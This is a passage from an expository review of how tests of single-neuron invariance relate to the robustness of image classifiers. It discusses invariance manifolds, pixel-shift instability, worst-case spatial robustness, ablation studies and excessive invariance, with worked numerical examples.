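Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, avoid this problem by learning a continuous family of images. A small network takes a pixel's coordinates and one extra number, z, and returns the pixel's brightness, so each value of z gives a whole image. As z increases, the image changes smoothly and eventually returns to where it started. They train the network to produce images that activate the neuron strongly, and that are similar when their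 z values are close and different when they are far apart. For the monkey neurons, training continued until the family averaged 90 percent of the maximum activation and no sampled image gave less than 85 percent.

To compare two neurons, the researchers take one neuron's family of images and shift, rotate, stretch or shear them all in the same way, with no other changes, to activate the other neuron as strongly as possible. The result can depend on which neuron's family they use. A simple cell's preferred stripes will activate a complex cell, but most of a complex cell's family will not activate a simple cell, because the phase is wrong. The method correctly sorted all 36 simulated neurons in a test with six known types.

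Their main results concern a network trained to predict how neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to photographs shown to two macaques. None of their neurons came from a classifier. The 100 best-predicted neurons fell into five groups. The two largest were simple and complex cells, and one of the others responded to checkerboard-like textures. Cadena and colleagues had also applied their method to a model of monkey V1, but they saw only simple and complex cells and concluded that V1 neurons probably have no other major invariances.

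If the smaller groups are real, they are evidence against that conclusion. Each contained neurons from both animals. A second predictive network with a different design also responded to the learned families 89 percent as strongly as to families learned from it directly. But Bashiri and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, and they can't rule out errors in the recordings. They say confirming the groups would require new experiments on living neurons.

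A one-parameter family of images may be too small to capture the invariances of neurons in a classifier's later layers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* estimates that the images found for one neuron, which represents the category "chickadee" (a bird), vary in about 10 to 30 independent ways.

### Compared with top-activation tests

A search can find a tolerance that no list of named transformations would include, but it is better at proving that a tolerance exists than at ruling one out. Measuring the activation is enough to confirm that a neuron still responds to a very different-looking image. When a search finds nothing, the neuron may be intolerant or the search may have failed. In a late hidden layer of the standard ResNet50, only 27 percent of Stretch-and-Squeeze runs reached their target activation. A top-activation test avoids this ambiguity for the transformations it covers, because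 the tester applies them directly.

A search also doesn't show how often the tolerated changes occur in real photographs. It returns the most extreme images it can find, and these may never occur outside the experiment. Suppose neuron A tolerates small shifts but not reversed brightness, and neuron B does the opposite. A search for large pixel changes would make B look far more invariant. Yet A is probably more useful for classifying photographs, because objects often appear in slightly different places but almost never with their brightness reversed.

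## Why invariant neurons do not guarantee a robust network

Anyone who judges a classifier's robustness by the invariance of its neurons assumes that invariant neurons are both necessary and sufficient for a robust output. Two small networks show that either assumption can be false.

### Two small networks

The first network works like the pair of neurons for sharp and blurred noses. Neuron A gives 10 for an upright cup and 0 for an upside-down one, neuron B does the reverse, and the score for "cup" is their sum. Both neurons get an invariance score of 0 when the tester turns their strongest images upside down, but the network's output doesn't change.

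The second network has one output neuron for "dog" and one for "wolf", each with a threshold of 5:

| | Dog neuron | Wolf neuron | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 3 | Dog |
| Rotated dog | 6 | 7 | Wolf |
| Wolf | 3 | 10 | Wolf |
| Rotated wolf | 2 | 9 | Wolf |

The dog neuron still fires on rotated dogs, and the wolf neuron still fires on rotated wolves, so both can get the top score of 100. Yet the network mislabels every rotated dog. A prediction stays correct only if the correct category's lead over its rival is larger than the correct category's fall plus the rival's rise. Here the lead is 7, and the fall and rise add up to 8.

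A top-activation test misses this because it tests the wolf neuron only on images of wolves, and the damage comes from the neuron's response to dogs. A neuron that fired on every rotated image, regardless of content, would score 100 because the global firing rate is measured on ordinary, untransformed images. A tester could detect such neurons by also measuring how often they fire on transformed copies of those images.

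### Small changes that add up

The problem doesn't go away when neurons are nearly invariant. Jang and colleagues warn that a high but imperfect degree of invariance may have nothing to do with robustness. Suppose that 200 neurons in the penultimate layer each have an activation of 1. Of these, 110 add 0.1 to the lead of "dog" over "wolf" and 90 subtract 0.1, so the lead is 2. Now a transformation lowers the first group to 0.89 and raises the second to 1.11. The lead becomes

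$$0.1 \times (110 \times 0.89 - 90 \times 1.11) = -0.2,$$

and the prediction flips, although every neuron has an invariance coefficient of at least 0.94. The changes have this effect only because they line up with the weights. If each neuron rose or fell by 0.11 at random, the lead would typically move by only about 0.16.

One can search for changes that line up. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for people to notice. On handwritten digits, these adversarial changes left no digits correctly labelled. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still labelled correctly.

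### Shifts of a single pixel

Nobody designs an ordinary shift to fool a network, but shifts can still change its prediction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped each photograph as in training and moved the crop by one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the network's first choice changed:

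| Network and software library | Cropped as in training | Shrunk, on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6 | 18 |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6 | 20 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 7 | 19 |
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14 | 29 |

The two copies of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but one was more than twice as unstable as the other on cropped photographs, so architecture alone doesn't determine how a network handles shifts. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, since some of the changed predictions must have corrected a wrong label.

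These networks were trained on randomly placed crops, but they became stable mainly on photographs that resembled the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. A top-activation test could therefore overestimate invariance if the photographs that activate a neuron most are also more typical than average.

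Blurring a feature map before shrinking it helps only partly. With this change, which Zhang proposed, a one-pixel shift still altered about 15 percent of predictions for shrunken photographs. Azulay and Weiss explain why with a small example. A single bright point passes through a blur with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and the network then keeps every second value:

| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
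| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |
| After subtracting 5 and applying a ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

(Their table gives 6 instead of the last 1, as if the ReLU left any value above 5 unchanged.) The total is perfectly invariant before the ReLU, but the ReLU destroys that invariance. Measuring the total before the ReLU would therefore give a correct result that doesn't hold for the output.

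One test of where real networks lose their stability used a separate classifier trained on the activations at each of several depths. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 percent of predictions from the early layers, and more from the deeper ones. Studies of single neurons often report that invariance grows with depth, so the two kinds of test can give opposite results. Comparing depths this way isn't entirely fair, because a classifier trained on early layers is usually much less accurate, and an inaccurate classifier can still be very consistent.

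They also trained a small network that never skips positions. It was exactly invariant to shifts and about 80 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, which is similar to the accuracy of a comparable network that does skip positions. Its neurons at single positions still respond differently when an object moves, but averaging over each map cancels the effect of the movement. This network is a real example of the first small network, whose output is stable even though its neurons are not invariant.

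### Average and worst cases

A network can handle most versions of an image and still fail on a few. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 percent in each direction. With 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, every image had

$$31 \times 5 \times 5 = 775$$

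versions. Random accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly after one random transformation. Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the network gets all 775 versions right. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the percentages were:

| Training | Original images | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
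| On the worst of ten random versions | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

The standard network labelled 76 of every 100 photographs correctly, but it mislabelled at least one transformed version of about 45 of those 76. The second network was slightly more accurate on transformed photographs than on the originals, so it was robust by the usual definition, but it mislabelled at least one version of two thirds of the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same random augmentation helped much more, raising worst-case accuracy from 2.8 to 58.9 percent.

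Cropping off part of the object doesn't explain the losses. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained the network on bordered pictures, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was only 15.4 percent.

Like random accuracy, the local firing rate in a top-activation test is an average. Suppose a prediction needs 20 neurons, and each one fires on 99 percent of the versions of an image. If they all fail on different versions, at least one is silent on 20 percent of the versions. A tester could also report a stricter figure, the share of the images that activate a neuron most strongly on which it fires for every version. This still would not show whether the neurons fail on the same versions or different ones.

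Finding the worst case also depends on the search method. Following the gradient towards larger errors reduced the standard ImageNet network's accuracy only to 63.1 percent, barely lower than with one random transformation. Trying ten random transformations of each image and keeping the worst reduced it to 47.8 percent. The error rises and falls many times as an image turns or shifts, so a gradient search gets stuck on a nearby peak.

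Robustness to one kind of change doesn't ensure robustness to another. On handwritten digits, training a network against small adversarial pixel changes lowered its worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts from 26.0 to 1.2 percent.

These networks are all old, so their error rates are not estimates for the classifiers of 2026. But *Lost in Translation: Modern Neural Networks Still Struggle With Small Realistic Image Transformations* (2024) reports that newer networks still have this weakness.

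### Removing single neurons

The tests so far compare outputs. Ablation, which sets a neuron's activations to zero, can test whether the network depends on that neuron. In this section, "neuron" means a whole channel.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether selective neurons matter more than others. If μ₁ is a neuron's average activation for its favourite category and μ₂ its average for all the others, its class selectivity is

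$$\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\mu_1 + \mu_2}.$$

A neuron whose activation averages 0.9 for buses and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Removing more selective neurons did not generally do more damage to the network. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in late layers.

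They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. As they removed more neurons, the five networks that did best on new images kept their accuracy longer than the five that did worst. A network that does well on new images apparently depends less on any single neuron, so the invariance of one neuron is a weaker guide to how the network behaves.

However, average accuracy can hide large effects of removing a neuron. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places and removed a neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the neurons in the last convolutional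 layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points.

The largest of 365 drops in accuracy will be partly due to chance, since each category had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random combinations of neurons. The largest drops were then smaller, so chance can't explain the whole effect. They also removed the neurons that mattered most to one category, one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy on that category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

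If a rotation silenced the bed neuron and changed nothing else, it would affect rotated images the same way as ablating the neuron. Accuracy would hardly change overall but would drop sharply for youth hostels. Real transformations change many neurons at once, so the total effect could be much larger, or the changes could cancel.

Single-neuron ablation can mislead when two neurons carry the same information, because removing either one does no harm even though removing both might be disastrous. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found features stored redundantly in different neurons. Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn a certain kind of neuron. Testing that requires changing the training, as Leavitt and Morcos did in their experiments on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability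 research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images. Selective neurons may therefore be common in accurate networks and still make them less robust.

None of these experiments ranked neurons by invariance. A researcher could test whether invariant neurons matter to robustness by removing the most invariant ones and comparing the loss on transformed images with the loss on ordinary ones.

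### Neurons or combinations of neurons

Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to measure. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, then did the same for random weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer. In both cases, the images in each set shared a feature, such as a round stroke in a handwritten digit. They concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole, and that single neurons are no better than random combinations for inspecting it.

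This has a direct consequence for invariance scores. Call the activations of the two cup neurons a and b, and describe the same pair with two other numbers:

$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| | a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cup | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverted cup | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | −7.1 |

The pair (u, v) carries the same information as (a, b), and with suitable weights the next layer can compute the same "cup" score from it. But u is perfectly invariant, while neither a nor b is invariant at all. Any score for single neurons therefore depends on which pair is used, even though the network's output can be the same with either. Measures of whole layers are meant to avoid this problem.

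The evidence from Szegedy and colleagues is fairly weak, since they judged the images by eye. Similar images tend to produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the images that most strongly activate almost any given combination will look alike. In ablations by Zhou and colleagues, removing random combinations also did less damage to particular categories than removing single neurons, which suggests that single neurons do have a special role. One reason to expect this is that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats a and b differently from u and v.

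A neuron can have a special role without having a single meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and that a network can represent more features than it has neurons.

### Invariance to the wrong changes

Invariance can also be harmful. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a "6" neuron that is invariant to half-turns will get a perfect score in a rotation test but confuse the two digits.

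Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two ways in which a classifier that labels an image correctly can go wrong when the image changes:

| | People see the same category | People see a different category |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label changes | Too sensitive | Possibly correct |
| The network's label stays the same | Correct | Too invariant |

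To look for errors of the second kind, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into as many numbers as the image contains. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the category scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores. They could give almost any image the scores of almost any other this way.

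The network classified ImageNet images nearly as well as VGG-19, with an error of 29.5 percent compared with 28.7 percent. A gradient search also found images of this kind for an ordinary 152-layer ResNet, though their scores matched only approximately. In all these cases, every output neuron is invariant or nearly invariant to a change that replaces the object in the picture.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels but does not encourage the network to use more features once a few are enough. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, whose position indicated the correct label. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training, but it mislabelled 73.8 percent of test digits without the extra pixel. When they instead used a background texture to indicate the label, then paired textures with digits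 at random in the test, the error was 87.8 percent. A neuron that responds only to the extra pixel is perfectly invariant to every change in the digit's shape, but the network needs information about that shape to recognise digits when the pixel is missing.

As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to guess the category from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make this impossible. This forces the information about the category into the scores. They report that the error fell by up to about 38 points, but this compares the improved network with a ResNet, which has a different design. In the same invertible network, the remedy lowered the error by 22 points with the extra pixel, from 57.1 to 34.7 percent, and by 14 points with the textures.

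Preventing one kind of error can cause the other. If training makes a classifier give the same label to everything within a certain distance of each image, it removes the sensitivity errors in that region, but the classifier will mislabel any images there that belong to another category. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the same conflict. A high invariance score is therefore desirable only if the transformation preserves the category, and the tester has to decide whether it does before measuring.

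### What a neuron test can add

Testing a classifier's output can show that it fails, but not where in the network the failure begins. Lin and colleagues object that such tests treat the network as a black box. These tests don't show whether the network has lost the information it needs or only rearranged it.

Suppose two networks have the same accuracy and both mislabel rotated cups. In the first, the neurons that detect handles and rims stop firing when the cup turns. In the second, they keep firing, but so does a neuron that responds to tilted edges, and its weight in the final layer favours "jug". A neuron test can distinguish the two networks, which matters for the repair because retraining the final layer might be enough for the second, while the first may need new features.

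Neuron tests also take little computation. With 10,000 photographs in ten versions each, a tester runs the network 100,000 times and can record every neuron during those runs. A full worst-case test on ImageNet would check all 775 versions of 50,000 photographs, which takes almost 39 million runs. Neuron tests save computation only over such worst-case searches and over experiments that retrain the network. An ordinary accuracy test on the same 100,000 images takes no more computation than the neuron test, although it needs labels and the neuron test does not.

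Combining invariance scores with ablation may be the most useful approach. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which category's accuracy would drop most if a neuron were removed, using measurements such as the neuron's class selectivity. They fitted the model to three copies of a network and tested it on two others. It predicted the right category out of 365 for about 38 percent of neurons, whereas random guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

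A tester could extend this to transformations. If ablation shows that the network relies on the bed neuron to recognize bedrooms, and an invariance test shows that the neuron stops responding when images are rotated, then rotation should reduce accuracy more for bedrooms than for waterfalls whose neuron still responds. Zhou and colleagues did not transform their images, so they did not test such predictions. Redundant neurons could make the drop in accuracy smaller than expected, and changes elsewhere in the network could make it larger.
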